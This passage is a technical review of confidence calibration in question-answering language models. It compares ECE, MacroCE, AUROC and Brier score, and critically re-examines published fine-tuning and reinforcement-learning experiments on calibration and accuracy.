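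Very narrow bins have the opposite problem. If a bin holds 20 answers with a confidence of 0.5, and each has a 50% chance of being right, luck alone produces an average gap of about 0.09 between confidence and accuracy. With 2,000 answers in the bin, the average gap is about 0.009. A small test set can therefore make a well-calibrated model look poorly calibrated.

Bins can have equal widths or hold equal numbers of answers. Jiang and colleagues used equal widths. Si, Min and colleagues (2022) compared the two methods on question-answering data in *Re-Examining Calibration* and found little difference. But with all-candidate ECE, equal widths can put most of the data in one bin. In the example above, three quarters of the options fall in the lowest bin.

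### Middling confidence and a low ECE

Si and colleagues gave a practical example of how a low ECE can mislead. Their system answered questions by extracting answers from retrieved Wikipedia passages, and about a quarter of its answers on the HotpotQA dataset were right. Temperature scaling moved every confidence on that dataset into the range from 0.1 to 0.5. This brought average confidence much closer to accuracy, but right and wrong answers had similar confidences, so a user still couldn't tell which to trust.

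They proposed another measure, MacroCE, which gives right and wrong answers equal weight however many there are of each. If the average confidence is c₊ on right answers and c₋ on wrong ones, it equals

$$\text{MacroCE} = \tfrac{1}{2}\bigl[(1-c_+) + c_-\bigr] = \tfrac{1}{2}\bigl[1-(c_+-c_-)\bigr].$$

On Natural Questions, temperature scaling cut the system's ECE from 0.271 to 0.040, but MacroCE fell only from 0.436 to 0.425. *CATfOOD* (2023), a paper on training question-answering models with altered examples, uses MacroCE because of ECE's shortcomings.

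Despite its name, MacroCE measures separation more than calibration. The second form of the equation shows that it depends only on the difference between the two averages, so any constant confidence scores 0.5 whatever the accuracy. It also rewards certainty. Suppose a model is right 70% of the time, and one recognisable group of its answers is right 80% of the time. Raising the confidence on that group always lowers MacroCE, so the best confidence for the group is 1 instead of 0.8. MacroCE can therefore only supplement ECE.

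### Accuracy, Brier score and AUROC

The more common measure of separation is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). It is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. For example, if three right answers have confidences of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6, and two wrong ones have 0.7 and 0.3, the right answer has the higher confidence in five of the six pairs, so the AUROC is 0.83. A value of 0.5 means confidence does not help to identify mistakes, and 1 means it separates right answers from wrong ones perfectly.

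Suppose half the questions in a test are easy and half are hard. Four models each get 95% of the easy ones and 45% of the hard ones right, which gives all of them an accuracy of 70%. They differ only in their confidence in the chosen answer:

| Confidence on easy questions | Confidence on hard questions | Top-answer ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.50 |
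| 0.70 | 0.70 | 0 | 0.21 | 0.50 |
| 0.95 | 0.45 | 0 | 0.15 | 0.80 |
| 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.80 |

ECE is the same for the model that always gives 0.70 and the one that gives 0.95 and 0.45, although only the second model's confidence shows which answers are more likely to be wrong. AUROC is the same for the models in the last two rows, although the one that gives 1.00 and 0.90 is badly overconfident. The Brier score separates all four models but doesn't show why a model scored badly. The reason matters because adjusting the temperature can correct overconfidence but has little effect on poor separation.

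Temperature scaling never changes the chosen answers, but it can change AUROC slightly because it can change how questions rank by confidence. Suppose the model's confidences are 0.60 and 0.40 on a two-option question, and 0.64, 0.12, 0.12 and 0.12 on a four-option one. At T = 2, the top confidence falls to 0.55 on the two-option question and 0.43 on the four-option one, which reverses their order.

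Accuracy needs its own column because fine-tuning can change it. A change in accuracy also affects AUROC, because AUROC then compares a different set of right and wrong answers.

### The 2021 experiment

Jiang and colleagues started from a model that Khashabi, Min and colleagues (2020) made in *UnifiedQA* by training T5 on eight question-answering datasets. For the 3-billion-parameter version used in the main experiments, the 3,000 further training steps covered 48,000 questions, counting repeats.

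The questions came from the training portions of seven multiple-choice datasets. Four cover science: the easy part of ARC, the elementary part of the AI2 Science Questions, OpenBookQA and QASC. The other three are CommonsenseQA; PIQA, which is about everyday physical tasks; and Winogrande, which asks what a word such as "it" refers to. The number of options ranges from two in PIQA and Winogrande to eight in QASC.

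The main test group was the remaining multiple-choice datasets: the harder part of ARC, the other AI2 questions, MCTest (children's stories), RACE (English exams from Chinese schools) and SIQA (social situations). Jiang and colleagues averaged accuracy and ECE across these datasets, so a small dataset counted as much as a large one. They also tested the models on MMLU, which is harder and has four options per question.

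For questions about passages, they trained on SQuAD 1.1 and NewsQA and tested on SQuAD 2, Quoref and ROPES. The results were:

| Model | ECE: main tests | ECE: MMLU | ECE: passages | Accuracy: main tests | Accuracy: MMLU | Accuracy: passages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| T5 | 0.231 | 0.248 | 0.166 | 0.313 | 0.268 | 0.191 |
| UnifiedQA | 0.095 | 0.222 | 0.114 | 0.769 | 0.437 | 0.401 |
| UnifiedQA, softmax | 0.065 | 0.161 | 0.110 | 0.767 | 0.433 | 0.394 |
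| UnifiedQA, margin | 0.057 | 0.144 | 0.112 | 0.769 | 0.431 | 0.391 |

The margin objective improved calibration on the multiple-choice tests more than the softmax objective did. It reduced ECE by 40% on the main tests and 35% on MMLU, compared with 32% and 27% for the softmax objective. Accuracy stayed within 0.6 percentage points of the original.

Even after margin training, the model was far from calibrated on MMLU. A model with the original UnifiedQA's accuracy that was always certain would have an all-candidate ECE of about 0.28. The original's ECE was 0.222, nearly four fifths of that value, and margin training reduced it to 0.144, about half of that value. If the margin-trained model was overconfident throughout, an all-candidate ECE of 0.144 corresponds to a top-answer ECE of roughly 0.29.

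### Why passage questions improved so little

On passage questions, the softmax objective lowered ECE by 0.004 and the margin objective by 0.002, while accuracy fell by 0.7 and 1.0 points respectively. Jiang and colleagues suspected that the candidate spans were partly to blame. In support of this, they found that UnifiedQA's confidence was spread more evenly over these spans than over the candidates in the main multiple-choice tests, with an average entropy (a measure of that spread) of 0.40 compared with 0.13.

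Missing answers could be another reason. With K candidates, the average confidence over all of them is always 1/K. If the right answer is among the candidates for only a share f of the questions, and at most one candidate counts as right, the average accuracy over all of them is f/K. Since ECE can't be smaller than the gap between the overall averages,

$$\text{ECE} \ge \frac{1-f}{K}.$$

If the right answer was among the five spans for 60% of the questions, the ECE could not fall below 0.08, however well the model distributed its confidence. Jiang and colleagues don't report the actual fraction, f, so we can't tell how much of the 0.114 could not have been removed by training. The same limit applies to temperature scaling and is a good reason to report how often a candidate set includes the right answer.

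### Other models and sizes

Jiang and colleagues repeated the multiple-choice experiment with an 11-billion-parameter UnifiedQA, and with BART (0.4 billion parameters) and GPT-2 large (0.7 billion) after training them by the UnifiedQA recipe. Each cell gives accuracy and then ECE on the main tests:

| Model | Before | Softmax | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| UnifiedQA, 3 billion | 0.769, 0.095 | 0.767, 0.065 | 0.769, 0.057 |
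| UnifiedQA, 11 billion | 0.816, 0.067 | 0.823, 0.041 | 0.819, 0.034 |
| BART | 0.662, 0.166 | 0.658, 0.097 | 0.632, 0.090 |
| GPT-2 large | 0.414, 0.243 | 0.434, 0.177 | 0.450, 0.123 |

The margin objective gave the lower ECE for all four models. For BART, however, its ECE was only 0.007 lower than the softmax objective's, and it lowered accuracy by three percentage points, whereas the softmax objective lowered it by 0.4. A user who needs correct answers would probably prefer the softmax version. For GPT-2, by contrast, margin training raised accuracy by 3.6 points and halved ECE.

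The 11-billion-parameter model was better calibrated than the smaller one even before the extra training. Its ECE on MMLU was 0.175, and fell to 0.129 with the softmax objective and 0.107 with the margin objective. Jiang and colleagues contrast the larger model's better calibration with the image classifiers of Guo and colleagues, where the larger network was more overconfident. Part of the difference between the two UnifiedQA models comes from accuracy, because a confident model has a lower ECE when it makes fewer mistakes. On MMLU, a model that was always certain would have an ECE of 0.28 at the smaller model's accuracy and 0.26 at the larger one's. The measured ECEs, 0.222 and 0.175, differ by more than that, so accuracy alone probably does not explain the difference.

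### Temperature, decision trees, paraphrases and retrieval

Jiang and colleagues then tried to improve the margin-trained model without changing its weights further. They tested temperature scaling, adding up the probabilities of paraphrased answers, and two other methods.

One method used gradient-boosted decision trees, which combine many small sets of yes-or-no rules. The trees computed a new confidence from the old one and several other features, including how evenly the model spread its confidence over the candidates, how probable the question text was under the model, and the lengths of the question and answer. The other method, retrieval, added the opening sentences of the most relevant Wikipedia article to the question. The combined method left out the decision trees and used the other three methods.

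| Added to the margin-trained model | Main tests: accuracy | Main tests: ECE | MMLU: accuracy | MMLU: ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.769 | 0.057 | 0.431 | 0.144 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.769 | 0.049 | 0.431 | 0.075 |
| Decision trees | 0.771 | 0.055 | 0.431 | 0.088 |
| Paraphrases | 0.767 | 0.051 | 0.429 | 0.122 |
| Retrieval | 0.744 | 0.051 | 0.432 | 0.130 |
| Temperature, paraphrases and retrieval | 0.748 | 0.044 | 0.431 | 0.079 |

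The combined method produced the best result on the main tests, reducing ECE from 0.095 for the original UnifiedQA to 0.044. But temperature scaling alone reduced it to 0.049 without losing any accuracy, while the combined method lost 2.1 points of accuracy, probably because of retrieval. On MMLU, temperature scaling alone was slightly better than the combined method.

The smaller models show the same pattern. Temperature scaling, which fits a single number, lowered the ECE of margin-trained BART from 0.090 to 0.064 and that of GPT-2 from 0.123 to 0.067. The combined method reached 0.065 and 0.069, and BART's accuracy dropped by another four points. For these two models, temperature scaling alone reduced ECE at least as much as the combination did and took far less work, although Jiang and colleagues call the methods complementary.

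The 11-billion-parameter model gained less. On the main tests, its ECE was 0.034 after margin training, 0.036 with temperature scaling and 0.032 with the combined method. On MMLU, however, the combined method lowered ECE from 0.107 to 0.085, compared with 0.098 for temperature scaling alone.

To see where paraphrasing worked, Jiang and colleagues also compared candidates whose confidence had moved by 20% in the right direction with candidates whose confidence had stayed the same. The average question length was 187 in the improved group and 320 in the unchanged group, so they concluded that paraphrasing mainly helps with short questions. This comparison leaves out candidates whose confidence moved in the wrong direction. If those are also more common among short questions, paraphrasing may have a larger effect on short questions in both directions.

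### A temperature that was too high

On the main tests, the combined method moved the high-confidence bars in UnifiedQA's reliability diagram from below the diagonal to above it, so the model went from overconfident to underconfident in that range.

Jiang and colleagues fitted the temperature on held-out questions from the seven training datasets, which gave T = 1.35. When they fitted it on the test datasets instead, they got 1.13, and the bars lay almost exactly on the diagonal. For a two-option question with an original confidence of 0.90, the confidence falls to 0.84 at a temperature of 1.35 and to 0.87 at 1.13.

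The better temperature can't be used in practice, because finding it required the answers to the test questions. But the difference shows that the best temperature depends on how overconfident the model is on a particular kind of question. The model was more overconfident on the training datasets, so the temperature that suited them was too high for the main tests.

Fine-tuning had a larger effect on held-out questions from the training datasets than on the main tests. ECE fell from 0.133 to 0.084 with the softmax objective and to 0.069 with the margin objective. The margin objective's reduction was 48%, compared with 40% on the main tests. Jiang and colleagues attribute the difference to the change of datasets. That is plausible, but the two groups of datasets also have different numbers of options per question, which affects all-candidate ECE.

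### Missing controls

The experiment doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the new objectives, because it had no control model with the same amount of extra likelihood training. Five of the seven training datasets were not among the eight that Khashabi and colleagues had used, so fine-tuning introduced new data as well as a new loss.

In the first rows of the main results, ordinary likelihood training alone turned T5 into UnifiedQA and lowered the ECE on the main tests from 0.231 to 0.095, a larger drop than either objective achieved afterwards. More of the same training might have lowered the ECE further, or it might have made the model more overconfident. GPT-2's rise in accuracy also suggests that it could still improve with more training.

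The multiple-choice results also lack a test of temperature scaling on its own. Jiang and colleagues report its ECE only on top of margin training, because that model was already the best calibrated, and not for the original UnifiedQA or the softmax-trained model. Fitting a single temperature might have achieved most of the calibration improvement that came from fine-tuning 3 billion parameters. On passage questions, applying a temperature to the original model lowered ECE from 0.114 to 0.107, which was better than fine-tuning with either objective.

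This gap also makes the ranking of the two objectives less reliable. Softmax training tends to widen the differences between scores, and temperature scaling narrows them, so the softmax-trained model may have benefited more from scaling. A fair test would train three copies of the model on the same questions, one each with the likelihood, softmax and margin losses, and then fit a temperature for each.

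The margin objective had the lower ECE in all six multiple-choice test comparisons, which covered four models on the main tests and the two sizes of UnifiedQA on MMLU. Both objectives used the same data and number of training steps, so extra training can't explain the difference. But Jiang and colleagues report no repeated runs or error bars, and the six results are not independent, because they share training data and test questions. A difference such as 0.090 against 0.097 for BART could be due to chance.

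The short training may explain why the margin objective did better than the softmax objective even though it is not a proper scoring rule. The model trained on 48,000 questions, which is less than one full pass, since five of the seven datasets alone contain about 72,000 training questions by Khashabi and colleagues' count. It was probably still far from the margin objective's minimum, where it would give every likely answer the same confidence. The ranking could change with much longer training.

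### Overlap between training and test data

Jiang and colleagues tested on different datasets to find out whether calibration carries over to new domains. But UnifiedQA's original training had already included ARC, MCTest and RACE, three of the five datasets in the main test group. *UnifiedQA-v2* (2022), which describes the model's successor, gives the same list. The test used separate portions of these datasets, so the model may not have been trained on the same questions, but it had been trained on questions with a similar style and subjects.

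This probably explains why the original UnifiedQA was better calibrated on the "new" datasets than on those used for calibration training, with an ECE of 0.095 compared with 0.133. Only two of the seven calibration training datasets had been part of UnifiedQA's original training. The overlap also left less room for improvement on the new datasets. Khashabi and colleagues report that the 3-billion-parameter UnifiedQA answers 95% of MCTest questions correctly. At that accuracy, even a model that was always certain would have an all-candidate ECE of 0.025.

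Some of the test data also came from the same sources as the calibration training data. ARC is a single collection of science questions. Calibration training used its easy part, and testing used its harder part, which consists of questions that two simple algorithms both got wrong, according to TensorFlow's dataset catalogue *unified qa*. The AI2 questions were similarly split by school level. The overlap is greater for passage questions, because SQuAD 2 contains most of SQuAD 1.1, according to Khashabi and colleagues.

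Of the five main test datasets, only SIQA was absent from both rounds of training, and Jiang and colleagues don't report its result separately. The best evidence that the improvement extends to unfamiliar questions is therefore MMLU, which was also absent from both rounds. Both objectives lowered ECE on MMLU by between 26% and 39% at both model sizes.

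## What calibration costs in accuracy

In the 2021 multiple-choice tests, the effect of training for calibration ranged from a three-percentage-point loss in accuracy for BART to a 3.6-point gain for GPT-2. These results cover one method and particular models, so they don't establish whether better calibration must reduce accuracy. Temperature scaling suggests that it need not, since it can improve calibration without changing any answers. However, Xiao, Hou and colleagues (2025) argue in *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models* that perfect calibration is impossible above a certain accuracy.

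### Preference training and overconfidence

The work on softmax and margin objectives starts from the overconfidence of chat models. Developers usually finish a chat model with preference training, such as direct preference optimization (DPO) or reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In RLHF, a second model learns to predict which responses people prefer and rewards the chat model for producing them.

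Raters often disagree about which of two responses is better. If 70% of them prefer one, a model that matched their preferences would give it 70% of the two responses' combined probability. According to Xiao and colleagues, preference training typically pushes the share above that level, an effect called preference collapse. The likely cause in DPO is the same as in the softmax objective. When a pair has only one verdict, the loss keeps falling as the gap between the two responses' log-probabilities widens.

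They argue that the effect carries over to exam questions, where the model puts nearly all its probability on one of the letters A to D, whether or not that letter is right. The evidence for this is indirect, because their experiments show that four preference-trained models are overconfident on multiple-choice questions but don't isolate the cause. They also chose these four models partly for their poor calibration and left out the official Llama 3.1 8B, which was reasonably well calibrated, so the results don't show how common the problem is.

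### The claimed accuracy threshold

Xiao and colleagues define a target model as the most accurate model with an ECE of zero. Call its accuracy a*. They then measure how far another model's confidences are from the target's:

$$\text{TCE} = \mathbb{E}_x\, \frac{1}{k} \sum_{j=1}^{k} \bigl|p^*_j(x) - \hat{p}_j(x)\bigr|,$$

where k is the number of options, p*ⱼ is the target's confidence in option j and p̂ⱼ is the other model's. They call this the target calibration error, or TCE, and state three bounds:

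- For every accuracy a, there is a model with that accuracy and a TCE of at most 2|a* − a|.
- Every model with accuracy a has a TCE of at least C|a* − a|, where C is a positive number.
- A model's class-wise ECE is never higher than its TCE.

The proof of the upper bound when a is above a* modifies the target model. It takes enough of the questions that the model gets wrong to make up the difference in accuracy, and replaces the model's confidences on them with complete certainty in the right answer. The new model agrees with the target model on all other questions, so the TCE grows only with the share of questions whose confidences were replaced.

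These bounds imply two regimes. A model with an accuracy below a* is "calibratable", meaning it could reach an ECE of zero without losing accuracy, while a model above a* is "non-calibratable" and will have some calibration error unless it gives up accuracy. In the paper's illustration, a* is 60%, so a model that gets 70% of the questions right could become perfectly calibrated only by getting more of them wrong.

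### A simple case against the threshold

A model that answers four-option questions with 70% accuracy can be perfectly calibrated without changing any of its answers. If it gives each chosen option a confidence of 0.70 and each of the other three 0.10, its confidence in every answer matches its accuracy, so the top-answer ECE is zero. Therefore, a* can't be 60%. The same adjustment works at any accuracy above chance.

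Class-wise ECE is stricter because it measures calibration for each letter separately, but a small lookup table can satisfy it too. Suppose that when the model chooses A, the right answer is A 60% of the time, B 20%, and C and D 10% each. Whenever the model chooses A, the table replaces its confidences with 0.6, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1, and it has a similar row for each other letter. These confidences match the frequencies by construction. An answer changes only if another letter is right more often than the chosen one, so any change raises accuracy.

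So every model has a perfectly calibrated counterpart that is at least as accurate. That makes a* the highest accuracy any model can reach. The lower bound on TCE doesn't change this, because it limits how close a model can be to the target, and a model can be far from the target and still be calibrated.

The proof of the bound on class-wise ECE assumes that the target's confidences are the true probabilities of each option on each question, but an ECE of zero guarantees only that they are right on average. Under that assumption, the target always picks the most likely answer, so again no model can be more accurate.

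A limit could still exist for a network that has to produce calibrated confidences with no table or temperature applied afterwards, because it might be unable to represent them. The bounds on TCE don't cover this case, since they assume that a model can represent any probability distribution. The claimed limit therefore doesn't restrict someone who can adjust the confidences after training. The constant confidence in the first example only proves that an ECE of zero requires no extra wrong answers, and isn't meant for use. Experiments are needed to determine whether a particular training method reduces accuracy.

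### Confidence targets for each bin

The method of Xiao and colleagues has two versions. The simpler one, calibration-aware fine-tuning (CFT), trains the model on multiple-choice questions with the ordinary likelihood loss on the correct letter. As they ran it, the loss had no calibration term. If the model already puts nearly all its probability on the four letters, CFT is almost the same as the softmax objective over those letters.

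The regularised version, RCFT, makes two changes. The likelihood loss also covers the text of the question, which is meant to teach the model more about the subject. A second loss pulls the confidences towards targets based on the model's own accuracy. Each pass through the data works as follows:

1. Sort the training questions into equal-width bins by the model's highest confidence.
2. Compute the share of right answers in each bin, q.
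3. For each question, set the target for the chosen option to the q of its bin, and divide the remaining 1 − q among the other options, keeping their order.
4. Train on the likelihood loss plus λ times the squared difference between the confidences and their targets.

Suppose the top bin holds 500 questions and the model gets 300 of them right, so q is 0.6. For a question in that bin with confidences of 0.94, 0.03, 0.02 and 0.01, the paper's formula gives targets of about 0.60, 0.14, 0.14 and 0.12. These targets are the same whether the chosen answer is right or wrong, so training on them teaches the model how confident to be on average but not which option to choose.

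Xiao and colleagues present this as an expectation-maximisation algorithm, which alternates between estimating hidden quantities and fitting a model to them. Their convergence argument covers only two-option questions with a cross-entropy loss and direct control of the probabilities. The experiments used four options, squared error and a neural network, so the guarantee doesn't apply to them.

### Accuracy beside ECE

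They trained four models of 7 or 8 billion parameters on 3,000 questions from MMLU, OpenBookQA and MedMCQA, a set of questions from Indian medical entrance exams. The test used 2,000 other questions from the same sources. Each cell gives accuracy and then top-answer ECE:

| Model | Original | Temperature scaling | CFT | RCFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 Tulu 8B | 0.623, 0.195 | 0.623, 0.113 | 0.641, 0.024 | 0.834, 0.090 |
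| Vicuna 7B | 0.434, 0.142 | 0.434, 0.060 | 0.448, 0.038 | 0.602, 0.047 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 0.621, 0.156 | 0.621, 0.067 | 0.661, 0.054 | 0.851, 0.099 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.633, 0.201 | 0.633, 0.080 | 0.651, 0.065 | 0.830, 0.098 |

CFT lowered ECE from 14.22–20.10% to 2.39–6.51%, and accuracy rose by 1.4 to 4.0 percentage points. This improvement came from supervised fine-tuning alone, because λ was zero in these runs. Xiao and colleagues report that adding the bin targets to CFT gave similar results.

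CFT had a lower top-answer ECE than temperature scaling on all four models, but a higher class-wise ECE (0.058 to 0.080, compared with 0.034 to 0.049). On the harder part of ARC, which was not in the training data, CFT's top-answer ECE was much lower than temperature scaling's for OLMo and Mistral and slightly higher for Llama and Vicuna.

Training on answer letters from exam questions could also have made the models worse at writing replies, which exam accuracy doesn't measure. To check, Xiao and colleagues had GPT-4 compare replies from each model before and after CFT. It picked the tuned version more often for Llama (52%) and OLMo (62%) but the original more often for Vicuna (54%) and Mistral (53%), so CFT did not consistently make replies worse.

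RCFT raised accuracy much more, by 17 to 23 points on the in-domain test but only 2 to 8 points on ARC. Such a large in-domain gain from 3,000 questions is surprising, so it would be worth checking for near-duplicates between the training and test sets. Xiao and colleagues attribute RCFT's higher ECE to the models having crossed the accuracy threshold. Ordinary overfitting, of the kind that makes softmax-trained models overconfident, explains the higher ECE without a threshold.

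Their test of different values of λ shows what the bin targets cost. Each cell again gives accuracy and then ECE:

| Model | λ = 0 | λ = 0.4 | λ = 1 | λ = 1.8 | Bin targets only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 0.896, 0.088 | 0.841, 0.154 | 0.834, 0.090 | 0.437, 0.018 | 0.248, 0.000 |
| Vicuna | 0.832, 0.122 | 0.732, 0.162 | 0.602, 0.047 | 0.388, 0.105 | 0.229, 0.013 |
| OLMo | 0.885, 0.100 | 0.843, 0.177 | 0.851, 0.099 | 0.490, 0.004 | 0.277, 0.003 |
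| Mistral | 0.909, 0.098 | 0.809, 0.132 | 0.830, 0.098 | 0.422, 0.037 | 0.267, 0.002 |

These figures hardly support Xiao and colleagues' recommendation of a moderate value, such as λ = 1, to balance accuracy and calibration. Compared with using no bin targets, λ = 1 left ECE practically unchanged on Llama, OLMo and Mistral and lowered their accuracy by 3 to 8 points. On Vicuna it lowered ECE from 0.122 to 0.047, but accuracy fell by 23 points. Setting λ = 0.4 made both accuracy and ECE worse on every model.

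Models trained on the bin targets alone had an ECE close to zero because they were guessing at random. The lookup table described above could have brought the ECE of the λ = 0 models close to zero while keeping their accuracy of 83% to 91%, so the loss of accuracy here comes from the training method.

### The 2026 re-run

In August 2026, a group that included four of the original authors used CFT as a comparison for a new method and got a very different result. Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Post-Hoc Temperature Scaling*, applied CFT to the same four models and again trained and tested on multiple-choice questions from the same sources:

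| Model | Accuracy: original | Accuracy: CFT | ECE: original | ECE: CFT | ECE: temperature scaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 0.668 | 0.717 | 0.178 | 0.241 | 0.022 |
| Vicuna | 0.447 | 0.564 | 0.058 | 0.239 | 0.029 |
| OLMo | 0.597 | 0.694 | 0.112 | 0.237 | 0.059 |
| Mistral | 0.598 | 0.672 | 0.335 | 0.245 | 0.056 |

(The ECEs of the original models are from the paper's out-of-domain test. Their accuracy is identical in both tests, so the questions are presumably the same.)

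CFT raised accuracy by 5 to 12 points, but its ECE was near 0.24 on all four models, and it made calibration worse on Llama, Vicuna and OLMo. Temperature scaling the original models gave an ECE between a tenth and a quarter as high. CFT's results here differ from those in 2025, when it seemed to improve both accuracy and calibration.

The two experiments used the same name for the method but not the same settings:

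| Setting | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Sources of questions | MMLU, MedMCQA, OpenBookQA | The same three and ARC |
| Training questions | 3,000 | 2,000 |
| Passes through the data | 5 | 5 |
| Learning rate | 0.000005 | 0.0001 |
| Batch size | 2 | 16 |
| Training steps | about 7,500 | about 625 |
| Rank of the added LoRA weights | 128 | 64 |
| Weight of the calibration loss relative to the likelihood loss | 0 | 0.001 |

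The calibration loss probably had little effect in either experiment, so both mainly tested ordinary supervised fine-tuning. The learning rate, which was 20 times higher in 2026, is the most obvious possible explanation for the difference in results. Large steps can lead a model to memorise its training questions, which makes it overconfident on new ones. The larger accuracy gains in 2026 also suggest that those models changed more. But the 2026 runs took only about a twelfth as many steps, so total training differed much less than the learning rates did. Neither paper varied one setting at a time. Running the 2026 code at the 2025 learning rate would be an easy way to test this explanation.

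Even the untuned models differed between the experiments. Vicuna's ECE fell from 0.142 in 2025 to 0.058 in 2026, while Mistral's rose from 0.201 to 0.335, so the mix of questions or the way of extracting confidence must also have changed. Temperature scaling also did much better in the re-run, with an ECE of 0.022 instead of 0.113 on Llama. In 2025, Xiao and colleagues chose the temperature by minimising ECE on validation questions, whereas Jin and colleagues minimised log loss, a proper scoring rule that usually gives a more stable fit.

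The re-run may also have put CFT at a disadvantage, because Jin and colleagues tried six combinations of settings per model for their own method on this test but only one for CFT. They did tune CFT's settings for questions with free-form answers, where it still had a higher average calibration error than the untuned models. So the re-run shows that fine-tuning on correct answers does not dependably restore calibration, though it doesn't prove that the 2025 results were wrong.

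### Supervised fine-tuning against reinforcement learning

Xie, Liu and Yao (2026) report a more favourable result for supervised fine-tuning in *Know When You're Wrong*. They trained three versions of Qwen3-4B, an open model whose developers had finished its training with reinforcement learning, on identical data from seven tasks. One version used supervised fine-tuning, another used DPO, and the third used group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a form of reinforcement learning that samples several replies to each question and favours those that earn more than the group's average reward.

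On the four classification tasks, confidence was the normalised confidence over the permitted labels. On the maths and trivia tasks, the model first wrote an answer and then judged whether it was correct. Confidence was the probability of "Yes" divided by the total for "Yes" and "No". The averages over all seven tasks were:

| Version | Accuracy | AUROC | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.782 | 0.806 | 0.163 |
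| Supervised fine-tuning | 0.820 | 0.879 | 0.034 |
| GRPO | 0.806 | 0.809 | 0.135 |
| DPO | 0.813 | 0.785 | 0.117 |

Supervised fine-tuning had the best average on all three measures, but accuracy on trivia questions without supporting text fell from 54.2% to 52.5%. The training data also included examples of the "Yes" or "No" judgement, so the model was trained on the same kind of confidence that the test measured.

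GRPO and DPO both lowered the average ECE, although the paper's abstract describes them as degrading the reliability of confidence. GRPO's improvement may be a side effect of higher accuracy. Its error rate fell by 2.4 points and its ECE by 2.8, roughly as expected if the model had stayed just as confident but made fewer mistakes. DPO lowered ECE somewhat more than its gain in accuracy would explain, but it also lowered AUROC, which means its confidence became worse at separating right answers from wrong ones.

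The source of the training answers can matter more for accuracy than the calibration method. Xie and colleagues found that accuracy on GSM8K's maths problems dropped from 92.5% to 83.1% when they fine-tuned on the dataset's original solutions, but rose from 92.5% to 94.6% when they used correct solutions the model had written itself. The model's own solutions match its usual way of reasoning, so training on them changes it less.

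In *Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs*, Yaldiz, Spiliopoulou and colleagues (2026) found a clearer trade-off. They trained Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters on 500 examples from either CommonsenseQA or a content-moderation dataset, then tested each model on the dataset it was trained on and a related one. GRPO was more accurate than supervised fine-tuning in 11 of the 12 comparisons, by about 3 points on average over all 12. Supervised fine-tuning had the lower ECE in all 12. For example, with the 4-billion-parameter model on CommonsenseQA, GRPO had 81.8% accuracy and an ECE of 0.170, while supervised fine-tuning had 79.1% accuracy and an ECE of 0.088.

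The GRPO models reasoned in writing before answering, while the supervised models answered at once. This difference affects both accuracy and what the confidence measures. Yaldiz and colleagues measured confidence as the probability of the final answer token. When they sampled 64 replies per question from the untrained models, that probability was above 0.99 in 95% to nearly 100% of the replies. They then replaced a model's reasoning with reasoning from another question that supported a different answer. The model switched to the new answer in 92% to 100% of cases, with confidence still close to 1.

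So the final token mostly copies the conclusion of the reasoning. The uncertainty is in which conclusion the model reaches:

$$P(Y \mid X) = \sum_{r} P(r \mid X)\, P(Y \mid X, r),$$

where r stands for a possible piece of reasoning. If 45 of 64 samples conclude that the answer is B, the model's probability of answering B is about 0.70, although each of those 45 replies has a final-token confidence above 0.99. The overconfidence that Yaldiz and colleagues attribute to reinforcement learning is therefore partly a result of measuring confidence after the reasoning has settled the answer.

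### When reward and calibration conflict

A short calculation shows how training for reward can work against calibration. Take again two candidates on a group of questions that the model can't tell apart, where the first is right on a share q and has a confidence of p. If the model samples its answers from these probabilities, its expected accuracy is

$$R = qp + (1-q)(1-p).$$

Let d be the gap between the two scores, so that p = 1/(1 + e^{−d}). The effects of a wider gap on expected accuracy and on the average softmax loss are

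$$\frac{dR}{dd} = (2q-1)\,p(1-p), \qquad \frac{dL}{dd} = p - q.$$

If q is above one half, widening the gap always raises expected accuracy, but it lowers the softmax loss only while p is below q. Once the model is overconfident, with p above q, training for calibration narrows the gap that training for accuracy would widen. For example, with q = 0.7 and p = 0.9, expected accuracy is 0.66. Calibrating the model to p = 0.7 lowers this to 0.58, while complete certainty (p = 1) would raise it to 0.70.

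This conflict depends on how the model picks its answers. If it always gives the most probable one, accuracy is 0.70 at every p above one half, and calibration does not reduce it. The calculation also assumes that the model samples its answers from the same probabilities it reports as confidence. Xie and colleagues suggest keeping those probabilities calibrated and sharpening them with a lower decoding temperature only when the model answers. The conflict also requires that the model cannot tell the questions apart. If it learns to recognise the ones on which the first candidate is right, accuracy and calibration can improve together.

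### A calibration loss inside reinforcement learning

Yaldiz and colleagues tried to keep the accuracy of GRPO and remove its overconfidence. Their method applies the usual GRPO loss to the reasoning and a separate cross-entropy loss to the final answer token. The target probability is 1 for the chosen answer if it is right, and equal across all options if it is wrong. The equal target lowers the model's confidence without pushing it towards a different answer from the one its reasoning supports.

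This method had a lower ECE than GRPO in all 12 comparisons, by between 3 and 8.4 points, but supervised fine-tuning had a lower ECE than this method in nine of them. The claim that the method preserves accuracy is mostly right, but on CommonsenseQA it was less accurate than GRPO by 2.7 points with the 4-billion-parameter model and 1.4 points with the 8-billion-parameter one. In the other ten comparisons, its accuracy ranged from 0.3 points below GRPO's to 2.4 points above.

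The equal-share target leaves some overconfidence even if training succeeds completely. Suppose the model is right on a share q of a group of questions with K options. Its average target for the chosen answer is

$$q + \frac{1-q}{K},$$

which is higher than q. With two options and an accuracy of 88%, the model would learn an average confidence of 0.94. On the moderation dataset, which has two options, this formula predicts an excess of 0.05 to 0.06 at the measured accuracies, and the measured ECE was 0.07 to 0.09. The bias may therefore account for much of the error that remained there. A Brier loss or a softmax loss on the correct option would not have this bias.

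### Choosing a checkpoint

Because the cost depends on the training run, the practical task is to choose among saved versions of the model, called checkpoints. The following procedure makes the trade-off explicit:

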